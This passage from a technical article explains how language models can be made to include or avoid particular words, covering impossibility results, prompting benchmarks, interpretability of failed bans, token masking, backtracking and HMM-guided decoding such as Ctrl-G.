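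Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that pass, has a further obstacle. Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, analyse this for models that learn from an automatic checker of answers. With a reward of 1 for passing and a penalty of strength β, the best possible result is a distribution proportional to

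*a*(*y*) × exp(*b*(*y*) / β)

The formula multiplies the probability of passing texts relative to failing ones by *e*^(1/β), so failing texts keep some probability. If half of the base model's texts pass and β is 0.1, even an ideally trained model fails about once in 22,000 texts. As β approaches zero, the formula approaches the target distribution. However, Kruszewski and colleagues argue that training then increasingly favours a small set of passing texts, because it minimises the divergence in the direction that hardly penalises lost variety, as with the model that always opens with B.

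In practice, programs sometimes give a token a probability of exactly zero. Computers round small enough probabilities down to zero, and many programs sample only from the most likely tokens, such as the top 50. Neither makes fine-tuning strict, because the tokens they remove depend on the text so far. The word "bad" may rank 5,000th after one sentence and third after another. To be strict, a method has to remove the word every time or check the finished text.

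### Theorem 1

Masking guarantees that the output satisfies the constraint, but it distorts the distribution. Rejection sampling from the base model gives the same guarantee and follows the target distribution exactly, but it may discard many drafts. Ideally, a model would write one token at a time, always satisfy the constraint and follow the target distribution exactly. Kim and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, if P ≠ NP, there are some base models and constraints for which no efficient model can do this.

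"Efficient" here means that the computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the text, such as its square or cube. All standard language models compute their next-token probabilities this quickly. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one may take far longer. Most computer scientists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

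The proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. One such formula is "(*x*₁ or not *x*₂ or *x*₃) and (not *x*₁ or not *x*₃)", where each variable is true (1) or false (0). The assignment 1, 1, 0 makes the formula true, whereas 0, 1, 0 makes the first bracket false. Checking one assignment is quick, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments, and if P ≠ NP, no efficient program can solve 3SAT for every formula.

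The theorem needs three premises:

1. P ≠ NP.
2. The base model is efficient and can write any formula followed by any assignment, whether or not the assignment makes the formula true. A model that picks symbols at random will do.
3. The constraint is efficient to check. It accepts a text if it consists of a formula and an assignment that makes the formula true.

The target distribution then contains exactly the correct pairs of a formula and a solution. No text in it begins with a formula that has no solution, because no ending could make that text pass.

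Suppose an efficient token-by-token model had this same distribution. Someone could then feed it a formula and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the formula's symbols. The product would be above zero if the formula has a solution and zero otherwise. This calculation takes polynomial time, so it would solve 3SAT efficiently. Every problem in NP can be translated into 3SAT, so P would equal NP, which contradicts the first premise.

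The difficulty is the same as in the example with A and B. The formula is the opening, and the model must compute its survival probability before writing it. This takes one multiplication for A and B, but for formulas, even deciding whether the probability is above zero is as hard as any problem in NP.

In their formal statement, Kim and colleagues define a token-by-token model as one that applies softmax to real numbers. Such a model gives every token a probability above zero, so it can't match a target distribution that excludes even one text it could write, whether or not P = NP. The theorem therefore adds something new only for models that can assign zero probability, such as masked ones. The proof also covers these models because it relies on their efficiency, not on the softmax.

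Kim and colleagues credit the idea to *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021), which also combines formulas with their solutions in strings of zeros and ones. It gives a correct string of *n* symbols a weight of (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹ and any other string a weight of zero. This is the same as filtering a base model that chooses between 0, 1 and stopping with equal probability, so the example was already a target distribution in Kim and colleagues' sense.

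The earlier result goes further in other respects. It allows the model to have more parameters for longer texts, as long as their number grows only polynomially, and it places no limit on the data or computing used to find them. But it assumes NP ⊄ P/poly, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Lin and colleagues also show that in some cases no efficient model can get all the next-token probabilities right to within a constant factor. This can happen even when the distribution gives every string a nonzero probability, so the difficulty isn't only in telling zero probabilities from nonzero ones.

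### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 is a worst-case result. It shows that some combination of base model and constraint is impossible to match, and the combination in the proof has little to do with product names or rude words. Kim and colleagues say they have not proved impossibility for a ban on "bad" or a requirement to include "good", but they know of no exact method for either and doubt that one exists.

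Simple constraints aren't always easy to handle, though. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) study the requirement that a text end at an exact length. They construct a base model that first writes a random true/false assignment to the variables of a logical formula. If the assignment makes the formula true, the model stops. If not, it writes one of two extra tokens and then stops. The probability of stopping right after the assignment equals the share of assignments that make the formula true, so computing it means counting the formula's solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any.

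In this construction, stopping on time is equivalent to avoiding the two extra tokens, so banning a couple of tokens can be just as hard if the base model is unusual enough. The difficulty here comes from the base model, which checks logical formulas as it writes, rather than from the constraint. It is an open question whether banning an ordinary word is comparably hard for the models people use.

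The exact calculation is so large in general because there are so many possible continuations. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". Calculating this directly means summing over every possible beginning, and for a text of 30 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10¹³⁶ of them. If each token were independent of the others, the probability would be easy to calculate, but such a model would write nonsense.

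Sampling exactly from the target distribution is easy if the constraint only fixes how a text begins, because the developer can supply the beginning and let the base model continue. It is also manageable for constraints with a compact automaton if the model's next-token probabilities depend only on the last few words, as in older "n-gram" models. A program can then track each combination of automaton state and recent words and compute the survival probabilities backwards from the end of the text. Pachet and Roy point out that this method doesn't work for general language models, whose predictions can depend on everything written so far.

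The theorem also allows strict models that distort the target distribution. The masked model in the A/B example and the one-sentence program are both strict and efficient. Kim and colleagues tried a simple strict rule for 30-token texts that had to contain "amazing": if the word hadn't appeared in the first 29 tokens, the program made it the last token. The divergence from the target was 6.06 nats, more than 16 times that of the A/B example. Theorem 1 also doesn't rule out a model that comes very close to the target without matching it. Kim and colleagues' own method, GUARD, trains such an approximation and then rejects drafts that don't meet the constraint.

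Finally, the theorem applies only to models that write the text from left to right without any intermediate work. When the base model picks zeros and ones at random, rejection sampling needs a fixed average number of drafts, 1/*Z*, to produce a correct pair of formula and solution. A distribution can thus be easy to sample as a whole even if these models cannot sample it token by token. But if a user supplies a difficult formula and asks only for the solution, almost every draft may fail.

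*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of texts that state a large number and then its two prime factors. A program can produce these by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model that writes from left to right has to write the product first and then factor it. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, any efficient model of this kind produces almost entirely the wrong distribution for long enough numbers. Lin and colleagues prove that letting a model write hidden text first can remove this kind of obstacle. For example, the model can write a hidden assignment of values to variables and then a formula that the assignment satisfies, so the reader sees only formulas that have a solution.

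## Asking the model to comply

The simplest way to get a product name into a description is to ask for it in the prompt. Because developers train models on instructions paired with suitable responses, adding "always name the product" makes descriptions that name it more likely. In the notation of the last section, the instruction replaces *a*(*y*) with a distribution with a higher acceptance rate.

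The acceptance rate still doesn't reach 1, because a prompt, like fine-tuning, changes only the logits and can't make any token's probability exactly zero. The outputs also don't follow the target distribution, because an extra instruction can change a text's tone, length or subject as well as its use of the word. But asking takes only a few extra tokens.

In experiments, asking the model to comply fails in anywhere from more than nine texts in ten to fewer than one in a thousand, depending on the model, the words and the prompt's other requirements.

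### Forbidding the obvious answer

Rana measured how often a ban fails when the banned word is the natural answer, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The 2,500 prompts come in five groups of 500: idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts, common sense ("A hammer is used to drive in ___"), short creative contexts and surreal sentences. A second model answered each candidate prompt without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept only the prompts where its answer matched that word.

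Each prompt has two versions. Both ask for exactly one English word, and one also forbids the intended word by name. Rana uses the version without the ban to calculate *P*₀, the probability that the model answers with the intended word, and calls this semantic pressure. The model then answers the version with the ban 16 times per prompt, which gives 40,000 samples.

| *P*₀, the word's probability without the ban | Prompts | Answers that contain the word despite the ban |
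| --- | --- | --- |
| Below .2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| .2 to .4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| .4 to .6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| .6 to .8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| .8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

The ban has an effect in the last row, since without it the model would give the word at least 80% of the time. But the ban also fails most often in that row, and those are the cases where a developer most needs it to work.

Rana fits a logistic curve to the samples, an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 1:

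probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 *P*₀))

For a word with *P*₀ = .5, the exponent is 2.95 − 1.38 = 1.57, and the curve gives a violation probability of 1 / (1 + 4.81), or about 17%. The curve describes averages well but single prompts poorly, because two words with the same *P*₀ can have very different violation rates. A developer can therefore use it to estimate how often a model will violate a whole class of requests, but not to decide that a particular request is safe.

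The task is also unusually hard. The model has to answer in one word, and Rana selected prompts with one clearly best answer, so obeying the ban usually means giving a worse answer or a wrong one. If "Paris" is banned, for example, no other single word names the capital of France. A story can avoid a forbidden word far more easily, so the 44% isn't a forecast for the children's reading app.

### What goes wrong inside the model

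To find out what separates failures from successes, Rana counts a prompt as a failure if the model's answer contains the banned word when the model always picks the most likely token. Of the 2,500 prompts, 624 failed. Among prompts with *P*₀ of at least .8, the ban lowered the word's probability by .90 on average in the successes and by only .19 in the failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since a prompt can hardly fail unless the word stays likely. But the definition doesn't determine where in the model the two groups diverge.

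The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer adds to a list of numbers that the model keeps for every position in the text, and the final list determines the logits. With a technique called the logit lens, Rana also converted the intermediate lists into probabilities. Up to layer 21 the forbidden word has almost no probability, with or without the ban. It emerges in layers 22 to 27. For the high-pressure prompts, it ends up as follows:

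| | Without the ban | With the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts that succeed | .93 | .22 |
| Prompts that fail | .94 | .86 |

Without the ban, the two groups are nearly identical.

In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions, such as the words of the ban, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In the last layer, attention lowers the forbidden word's logit by 1.2 in the successes and 0.8 in the failures, while the feed-forward network raises it by 9.7 in the successes and 12.4 in the failures. Both parts contribute to the failures, but the feed-forward network differs more between the two cases.

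Because these results are correlational, Rana also tested for causation. For 250 prompts, Rana ran the model with the ban but replaced one layer's activations at the answer position with those from the run without it. Replacing any of layers 0 to 17 made almost no difference. When the ban had worked, replacing the last layer raised the banned word's probability by 0.38, because it removed the suppression. When the ban had failed, replacing a late layer lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the ban had made the word *more* likely in some of these cases.

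Most failed bans come from weak or missing suppression in the last layers. A popular explanation, that naming a word primes the model to produce it, accounts for a minority. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures, compared with 13% of the successes. It lowered the probability by more than .1, but not by enough, in another 40% of the failures, and changed it little in the remaining 33%.

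Rana also tested a second sign of priming, the model attending more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". This occurred in 90% of the failures but also in 93% of the successes, so it isn't strong evidence that priming causes the failures.

Priming matters most for words the model was unlikely to use anyway. When *P*₀ was below .2, the ban lowered the word's probability by .02 on average in 942 successes and raised it by .41 in 62 failures. These changes roughly cancel out, so the ban did no good on average for these words. A developer who bans a long list of unlikely words in a prompt as a precaution may gain nothing, at least with a model like this one.

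Rana suggests describing the forbidden category instead, with an instruction such as "do not mention any cities", but hasn't tested this. It could help only with the primed failures, and it leaves the model to decide what belongs to the category. All of these results come from one small model and from a corrected version of the paper, for which Rana reran every experiment after finding errors in several of the original measurements.

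### The white bear

Psychologists have found that people who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more, an effect known as ironic rebound. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each of their 5,000 prompts introduces a topic, tells the model not to mention a word, and continues with up to 1,024 tokens of filler. They measured the probability the model gave the forbidden word at the end of each prompt.

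The banned word was more likely soon after the ban than after the longest fillers. This rebound was strongest when the filler was about the same topic, weaker when it was grammatical but had little content, and weakest when it repeated the surrounding content. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound. Mann and colleagues attribute most of the effect to 15 to 20 attention heads, mainly in the middle layers.

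Mann and colleagues provide weaker evidence about failed bans than Rana does. Their baseline is the banned word's probability after the longest fillers, assuming the ban has worn off by then. But a recent mention can itself make a word more likely, and this comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of "do not". Some of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, were not trained to follow instructions. Rana also counted actual answers, whereas Mann and colleagues measured probability, which can rise without the model using the banned word. The two papers locate the problem in different parts of different models, so neither location has been shown to hold generally.

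Negative wording can also fail in the opposite way. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tests requests to use a keyword exactly once. Six models, including versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, complied 77.4% of the time when the request was positive, 55.3% when the same requirement was phrased as a negation, and only 44.3% when it was phrased with "avoid". In most of the additional failures, the keyword was missing. Across seven models, the share of texts without it rose from 22.8% to 58.9%. "Avoid" evidently suppresses words, even one that the text is supposed to contain. The shop would do better to ask for the product name directly than to tell the model to avoid leaving it out.

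### Requiring several words at once

Early work found that models could include a few required words but often omitted some when given many. In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) prompted models to write a sentence containing a set of keywords for everyday concepts, taken from CommonGen. GPT-3.5 included every keyword 98% of the time when there were three, but only 13% of the time when there were 15.

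Compound words were particularly difficult. GPT-4 split 42% of them into their parts. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model that had to use "courthouse" wrote about a basketball court beside a player's house. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more likely to include the first keywords in the list, while Llama 2 7B was more likely to include the last ones.

Li and colleagues reduce missed keywords by dividing the task. The model writes a text, and a program checks which keywords are missing. The model then writes another text with only the missing keywords, and the method merges the two. This repeats until every keyword is present or the method reaches a set number of rounds. On the task with 15 keywords, Llama 2 7B originally failed about 96% of the time, compared with about 3% with up to four rounds.

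Discarding failed texts and starting again helped much less. If 96% of drafts fail, five independent drafts will all fail 82% of the time. Starting again also discards the keywords that the last draft included correctly, whereas dividing the task keeps them.

The method also worked for recipes that had to use every ingredient on a list. The table shows the share of recipes that did.

| Model | 5 ingredients | 10 ingredients | 15 ingredients |
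| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 42% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 80% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B, divided task | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5, divided task | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Many of the undivided recipes opened by naming the dish, such as chicken and mushroom risotto. If the opening mentioned only a few of the ingredients, the model tended to leave out the rest. As in the last section, an early choice of words can make the constraint hard to satisfy later.

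Dividing the task requires extra calls to the model, and merging can make a text less coherent. In a small test with GPT-4o, five volunteers rated 20 texts from each method and gave the merged ones 4.88 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 4.94 for ordinary ones. The method does not strictly guarantee that every keyword appears either, because it can reach its limit with some still missing.

A benchmark that gives credit for partial success can hide the difficulty. Papers on controlled generation usually use their own tests, so Lorandi and Belz (2025) ran systems on the same inputs and scored them the same way in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. In the keyword test, each system had to continue a short text using four given words, such as "torpedo", "headquarters", "infantry" and "battlefield".

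| System | At least one keyword | All four keywords |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 89.8% | 27.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, with two examples | 62.5% | 17.7% |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 63.6% | 28.8% |
| Falcon 40B, with two examples | 77.1% | 27.0% |
| C BART | 100% | 100% |

The first column is nearly irrelevant to a product description that must include four particular words. Adding examples to the prompt, as is often advised, didn't increase how often either model included all four.

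C BART, a smaller model that its developers fine-tuned for this one task, revises a text by inserting and replacing tokens. It got a perfect score, but its text was less fluent, scoring 9.7 on a fluency measure compared with 13.2 for Llama 2 with instructions only. The comparison is also unfair to prompting with current models, because Llama 2 and Falcon date from 2023.

### How newer models do

Commercial models from 2025 did much better. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, tested seven models on 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews, FAQ entries and internal memos. Each prompt contained 1 to 20 instructions, which could include keywords to use or avoid.

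| Model | Used the required keywords | Avoided the forbidden keywords |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.4% | 80.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 93.7% | 74.8% |

Purpura and colleagues scored each text between 0 and 1 on each instruction and counted 0.5 as a pass, so a text could pass without fully meeting the instruction.

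The figures for forbidden words should also be compared with how often the model would have used the words without a ban, which a compliance rate doesn't show. If a word would hardly ever appear in a memo about a savings account, a model can score 99.9% even if the ban has no effect. In the Taboo game of *Don't Say It!*, by contrast, models without a ban avoided every forbidden word in only 25% to 34% of their descriptions.

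A more recent benchmark, from *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), covers 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, and checks every text with fixed rules. The models complied 98% of the time on average when the only instruction was to include certain words, and equally often when it was to leave out a word. Both rates fell when prompts included other instructions. Averaged over prompts with 1 to 12 instructions, they were 80% for required words and 90% for a forbidden one.

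Small failure rates add up when every instruction has to hold. A model that meets each of ten instructions 98% of the time will meet all ten in about 82% of texts, if the failures are independent. Vasileva finds that they nearly are, except where several instructions depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, met 79.8% of all instructions but met every instruction in only 64.2% of prompts, and that share fell below half at seven instructions. Much of the difficulty comes from instructions about counting and structure, which are harder for models than including a word.

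In *IFHierBench*, Mao and Chen (2026) find the same gap and also test instructions that apply to only part of a text. The shop, for example, might want the product name in the headline, not just somewhere in the description. When instructions applied to the whole response, GPT-5.5 followed 95.2% of them and followed every instruction in 86.7% of prompts. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 93.0% and 78.7%. In prompts with three levels of nesting, such as an item in a list inside a section of a structured answer, the two models followed every instruction in only 35.3% and 22.7% of prompts. Keyword instructions were not among the five hardest kinds, which mostly involved exact lengths and counts.

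OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which probably comply more often. A 7-billion-parameter model's failure to avoid "Paris" certainly doesn't show what the best models do with a single banned word. But these benchmarks don't show whether prompting would work for the children's app either, because the app would have to put hundreds of words into its prompt, while Vasileva's ban covers only one.

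Long prompts can also contain contradictory instructions. The shop's instructions might require the name "Arc lamp" and, fifty lines later, ban the word "lamp". He and colleagues added such conflicts to requests for emails, stories and other texts. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text in 97.5% of cases without telling the user that it had ignored part of the instructions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned the conflict in 45% of cases, usually to ask for clarification. Yet when He and colleagues asked Claude directly whether instructions conflicted, it scored an average of 87.3% on a measure that penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms. Developers can therefore find many contradictions by asking a model to check a prompt before they use it.

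Vasileva tested prompts with contradictory instructions, such as a ban on the letter "e" and a requirement to use the word "telephone". Across all 15 models, the output tended to include the required word. But when one instruction banned digits and another set a requirement for the sum of the numbers in the text, the models tended to follow the ban. A developer therefore can't assume that models generally favor requirements over bans, or the reverse.

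### Repeating, reasoning and self-checking

There is little direct evidence that repeating an instruction helps. Repetitive filler produced the least rebound in Mann and colleagues' prompts, but they describe it as restating the surrounding content without naming the forbidden word, so it didn't repeat the ban. Purpura and colleagues found that Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek followed instructions near the beginning of a list more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral did better with later ones. Stating an important instruction at both ends would cover both cases, but they didn't test this.

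Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which lets them go through the instructions first. In *Don't Say It!*, reasoning raised the compliance of GPT-OSS-20B and eliminated its verbatim use of forbidden words, though the model still used related forms. Mao and Chen ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 with a high reasoning setting and examined their reasoning on the most deeply nested prompts. Claude almost always began by copying out the requirements as a numbered list, while GPT-5.5 addressed the requirements one at a time. These were the two best models in the test, but they may also have been the largest, and Mao and Chen didn't run them without reasoning, so the results don't show how much the reasoning contributed.

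Vasileva tested two related techniques on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One was telling the model to plan before writing. Planning made no consistent difference compared with a control that had the same number of tokens available.

The second technique was to return the finished text to the model and ask it to check and revise its work. This raised the share of fully satisfied prompts by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. It also requires a second pass over every text, including those that were already right.

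A developer has little reason to rely on the model's own check for a lexical constraint, because a few lines of code can find a missing product name faster, more cheaply and without error. The program can then add exactly what is missing to the model's next prompt, as in the divided task. Self-checking makes more sense for requirements that code can't test, such as using "demo" in the sense of a product demonstration, but the model may accept its own mistake, so its check adds no guarantee.

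### What a 99% compliance rate means

If a model complies 99% of the time, a user who makes 100 requests has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, since .99¹⁰⁰ is about .37. A service that generates 100,000 stories a day will publish about 1,000 that contain a forbidden word. Even at the 99.94% compliance rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash in Purpura and colleagues' test, it would publish about 60 a day.

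That last figure is less certain than it looks. The prompts contained an average of 10.5 of the 21 possible instructions, so each instruction appeared in roughly 2,000 prompts, and a compliance rate of 99.94% means about one observed failure. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of more than two in a thousand, or over 200 stories a day.

A compliance rate also depends on the requests in the test. Rana's model broke the ban in about 23% of all samples, but it almost never failed on some prompts and failed nearly half the time on others, so a different mix of prompts would have produced a different average. Real users won't send the mix Rana chose, and some will look for prompts that make the model fail. A child who wants the reading app to print a rude word can ask for a rhyme or a well-known saying that leaves only one natural way to finish the line.

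## Blocking tokens and planning ahead during generation

A program that can change the next-token probabilities can block a rude rhyme by setting the rude word's probability to zero. The model then has to finish the line another way, however natural the rude word would have been. Including a required word is harder, because the words before it have to leave a suitable place for it.

### Masking tokens

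A masking program repeats four steps for every token:

1. The model computes a logit for each token in the vocabulary.
2. The program works out which tokens would break the constraint if they came next.
3. It replaces their logits with −∞. Since *e* to the power of −∞ is 0, softmax gives these tokens a probability of exactly zero and rescales the others to add up to one.
4. It draws a token and adds it to the text.

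Only the second step depends on the constraint, and an automaton lets the program do most of that work in advance. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) describes the usual solution, a table that lists the valid tokens for each state. If the string "snowing" is banned and the automaton reads letters, then in state 4, after "snow", the table excludes "ing" but allows "in". In state 6, after "snowin", it excludes every token that starts with "g". The program only has to look up the current state, and the ban holds however the word is split into tokens. Dang and colleagues measured a small slowdown, 8%, for masks that enforce a data format.

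Masking suits this ban because the ban is prefix-checkable, meaning that a text that fails it still fails however the text continues. In symbols, *b*(*y*) = 0 implies *b*(*yz*) = 0 for every continuation *z*. The program can therefore run the test after each token, without waiting for the full text. It can also stop at any point, because a text that has avoided the string so far passes.

A ban on a whole word almost has this property. If the reading app bans "ass" only as a whole word, the model may still write those letters as the start of "assist". The mask can act only on the next token, where it blocks spaces, punctuation and the end marker. This keeps the banned word out unless a length limit cuts the text off after "ass", but the model may have to turn an insult into "assistant" where that makes no sense.

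Developers who can only use an API's logit-bias setting have to apply the same ban at every step, so they can't block "ing" after "snow" without blocking it throughout the output.

### Going back after a forbidden word

A program can let the model finish a forbidden word and then delete it, instead of blocking the word's last token. One method in *Don't Say It!* does this by comparing the stem of each completed word with the forbidden stems. If the program finds a match, it returns to the word's first token, blocks that token at that position and lets the model continue from there.

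In the earlier example, the model has written "It was" and gives "snow" a probability of .1 and then "ing" a probability of .3. With "ing" masked, the model still starts the word with "snow" 10% of the time. With backtracking, the program deletes "snowing" in 3% of cases and draws a different first token, so only 7% of the words start with "snow". When the base model writes a word other than "snowing" here, that word starts with "snow" 7.2% of the time (.07 / .97), so backtracking comes closer than the mask. But backtracking doesn't change the probability of "It was", just as the mask in the A/B example didn't change the probability of the opening. It also prevents "snowman" at that position once the model has tried "snowing".

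Backtracking discards some tokens the model has already generated. A chatbot that shows its reply as the model writes it also has to hold back each word until the program has checked it, and it has to hold back more text to check for banned phrases.

*Antislop* (2025) applies the idea to stock phrases such as "voice barely above a whisper". Its program waits until the model has written the whole phrase, because blocking the first token in advance would prevent many harmless sentences. It then returns to the first token and multiplies its probability by 10^(−10*s*), where *s* is a strength between 0 and 1. At *s* = .1, the factor is one tenth, and a token that had a probability of .9 still has .47 after rescaling. If the model draws the same token again, the program allows the phrase. This "softbanning" suits matters of style, but it can't strictly guarantee that a phrase won't appear, so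 it is unsuitable for the children's word list.

A program may have to go back further than one word. In *Large Language Model Meets Constraint Propagation* (Bonlarron, De Maria and colleagues, 2025), a program takes a language model's 50 most likely next tokens and removes those that conflict with the constraint. If none remain, it returns to an earlier choice and tries another. With "the", "and" and "of" banned from a text of four sentences, the program found three texts with 430 calls to the model and went back only 34 times. When it had to write two sentences of exactly 14 words and 72 to 74 characters each, it found none after going back 447 times. It found two after Bonlarron and colleagues added a second model that previews the next words, because the program could then abandon unworkable beginnings sooner.

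### Why required words need planning

The shop's requirement isn't prefix-checkable, because a text that doesn't yet include the lamp's name may still include it later. A mask can therefore block almost nothing except the end marker, which it can block until the name appears. If the mask also counts the remaining tokens, it can force the name by blocking everything else when there is only just enough room left for it. Until then, the requirement doesn't affect what the model writes.

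Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with a sentence that must end with "in the park". Under a masking program named guidance, the model wrote a fragment about a silhouette, ending with "an heavily secured.in the park". The text satisfies the constraint, but nothing before the required phrase leads up to it.

*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) gives a more recent example. A keyword from a list had to appear on both sides of the word "and". Under the masking program XGrammar, the model wrote a complete sentence about an actress who curls her hair, then the word "end" 46 times, and finally "and uses". The model probably wrote out "end" because the mask had blocked the end marker where the model would otherwise have stopped.

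Machine translation researchers worked on making systems include required words before today's chatbots existed, because clients often insist on particular terms. They usually generated text with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with likely next tokens and retains the most probable results. Ordinary beam search soon drops a partial text that contains an unlikely required word. Hokamp and Liu (2017) prevented this by grouping partial texts by how much of the required material they contain, so each is compared only with others in its group. Post and Vilar (2018) divided a fixed total number of partial texts among the groups, so the amount of computation no longer grew with the number of required words.

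NeuroLogic, from 2021, extended constrained beam search to logical combinations of required and forbidden words. Its successor, A\*esque, also looks ahead and favours partial texts closer to satisfying the constraint. All of these methods search for one high-scoring text instead of sampling, so the shop would get the same description every time it sent the same prompt. The search is also not designed to follow the target distribution.

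### How Ctrl-G looks ahead

The exact rule for sampling from the target distribution multiplies each token's probability by its survival probability, the chance that the base model will end up with a passing text. A language model offers no practical way to calculate this chance, so Zhang and colleagues' system, Ctrl-G, calculates it for a much simpler model:

*p*(*v* | text so far) ∝ *a*(*v* | text so far) × *p*ₕₘₘ(constraint met | text so far, then *v*)

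The sign ∝ means that the program divides the products by their total, so that they add up to one.

The simpler model is a hidden Markov model, or HMM. At every position in the text, it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. Each state has probabilities for which token the HMM produces and which state comes next. Once the current hidden state is known, the earlier tokens don't affect the rest of the text. This is a poor description of language, but it makes the calculation feasible because the program doesn't have to treat every possible beginning separately.

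The developer distils the HMM from the language model by sampling many texts from the language model and training the HMM on them to reduce the KL divergence between the two models. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues used 5 million samples and an HMM with 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters. The developer does this only once, because the HMM doesn't depend on the constraint. Each new constraint needs only a new automaton, such as the three-state machine for "gets cold".

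Before the model starts writing, the program fills in a table with the probability that the automaton will finish in an accepting state, for every combination of hidden state, automaton state and number of remaining tokens. The program works backwards from the end of the text. With no tokens left, the probability is 1 in an accepting state and 0 in any other. For each earlier entry, the program multiplies the probability of each possible pair of next hidden state and next token by the table entry that pair leads to, then adds up the results.

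Suppose that a description must contain the token "Arc" and that the HMM has only two hidden states. In state D, for describing, it never writes "Arc". In state N, for naming, it writes "Arc" 80% of the time. From D it moves to N with a probability of .1, and from N it stays in N with a probability of .5. As long as "Arc" hasn't appeared, the table looks like this:

| Tokens left | HMM now in D | HMM now in N |
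| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | .08 | .40 |
| 2 | .16 | .48 |

With one token left, the HMM has to move from D to N and then write "Arc", which has a chance of .1 × .8 = .08. With two tokens left, it can stay in D, which leaves a .08 chance of writing "Arc" as the last token. It can also move to N and either write "Arc" immediately or write another word, which leaves a .40 chance of writing "Arc" as the last token. The total chance is .9 × .08 + .1 × (.8 + .2 × .40) = .16.

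Suppose the language model gives "The" a probability of .25 and "Soft" .75 as the next token, with two more tokens to follow. The HMM is in N after "The" and in D after "Soft". The products are .25 × .48 = .12 and .75 × .16 = .12, so Ctrl-G picks each word half the time. If only one token were to follow, "The" would have a probability of .625. A mask would keep the probabilities at .25 and .75 in both cases, because "Arc" can still appear after either word.

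The program can't observe the hidden state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state, given the text so far, and uses these probabilities as weights to average the table's entries. After the required word has appeared, every next token has an estimate of 1, so the language model continues without guidance, as *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) points out for a later system built on Ctrl-G.

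When the sentence had to end in "in the park", Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

The time to generate a text grows at most in proportion to *nmh*², where *n* is the maximum number of tokens, *m* is the number of transitions in the automaton and *h* is the number of hidden states (not the survival probability, as earlier). Doubling the number of hidden states quadruples the work, and 32,768 hidden states form more than a billion pairs of current and next state. The extra time per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

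Dang and colleagues later measured how much similar guidance slowed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Generation took 3.1 times as long as usual when the HMM had 1,024 hidden states and 10.2 times as long when it had 16,384. Sampling the training texts took about two hours on one kind of fast processor, and training the HMM took up to three more hours.

### Results in 2024 and since

*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) introduced GeLaTo, the forerunner of Ctrl-G. GeLaTo also guided a language model with an HMM, but it could handle only required keywords. Zhang and colleagues compared both systems with older ones on CommonGen, a keyword benchmark. All used versions of GPT-2 Large. BLEU-4 measures how much the output overlaps with reference sentences.

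| System | Sentences with every concept | BLEU-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FUDGE | 47.0% | 24.6 |
| A\*esque | 98.8% | 28.2 |
| GeLaTo | 100% | 29.0 |
| Ctrl-G | 100% | 31.5 |

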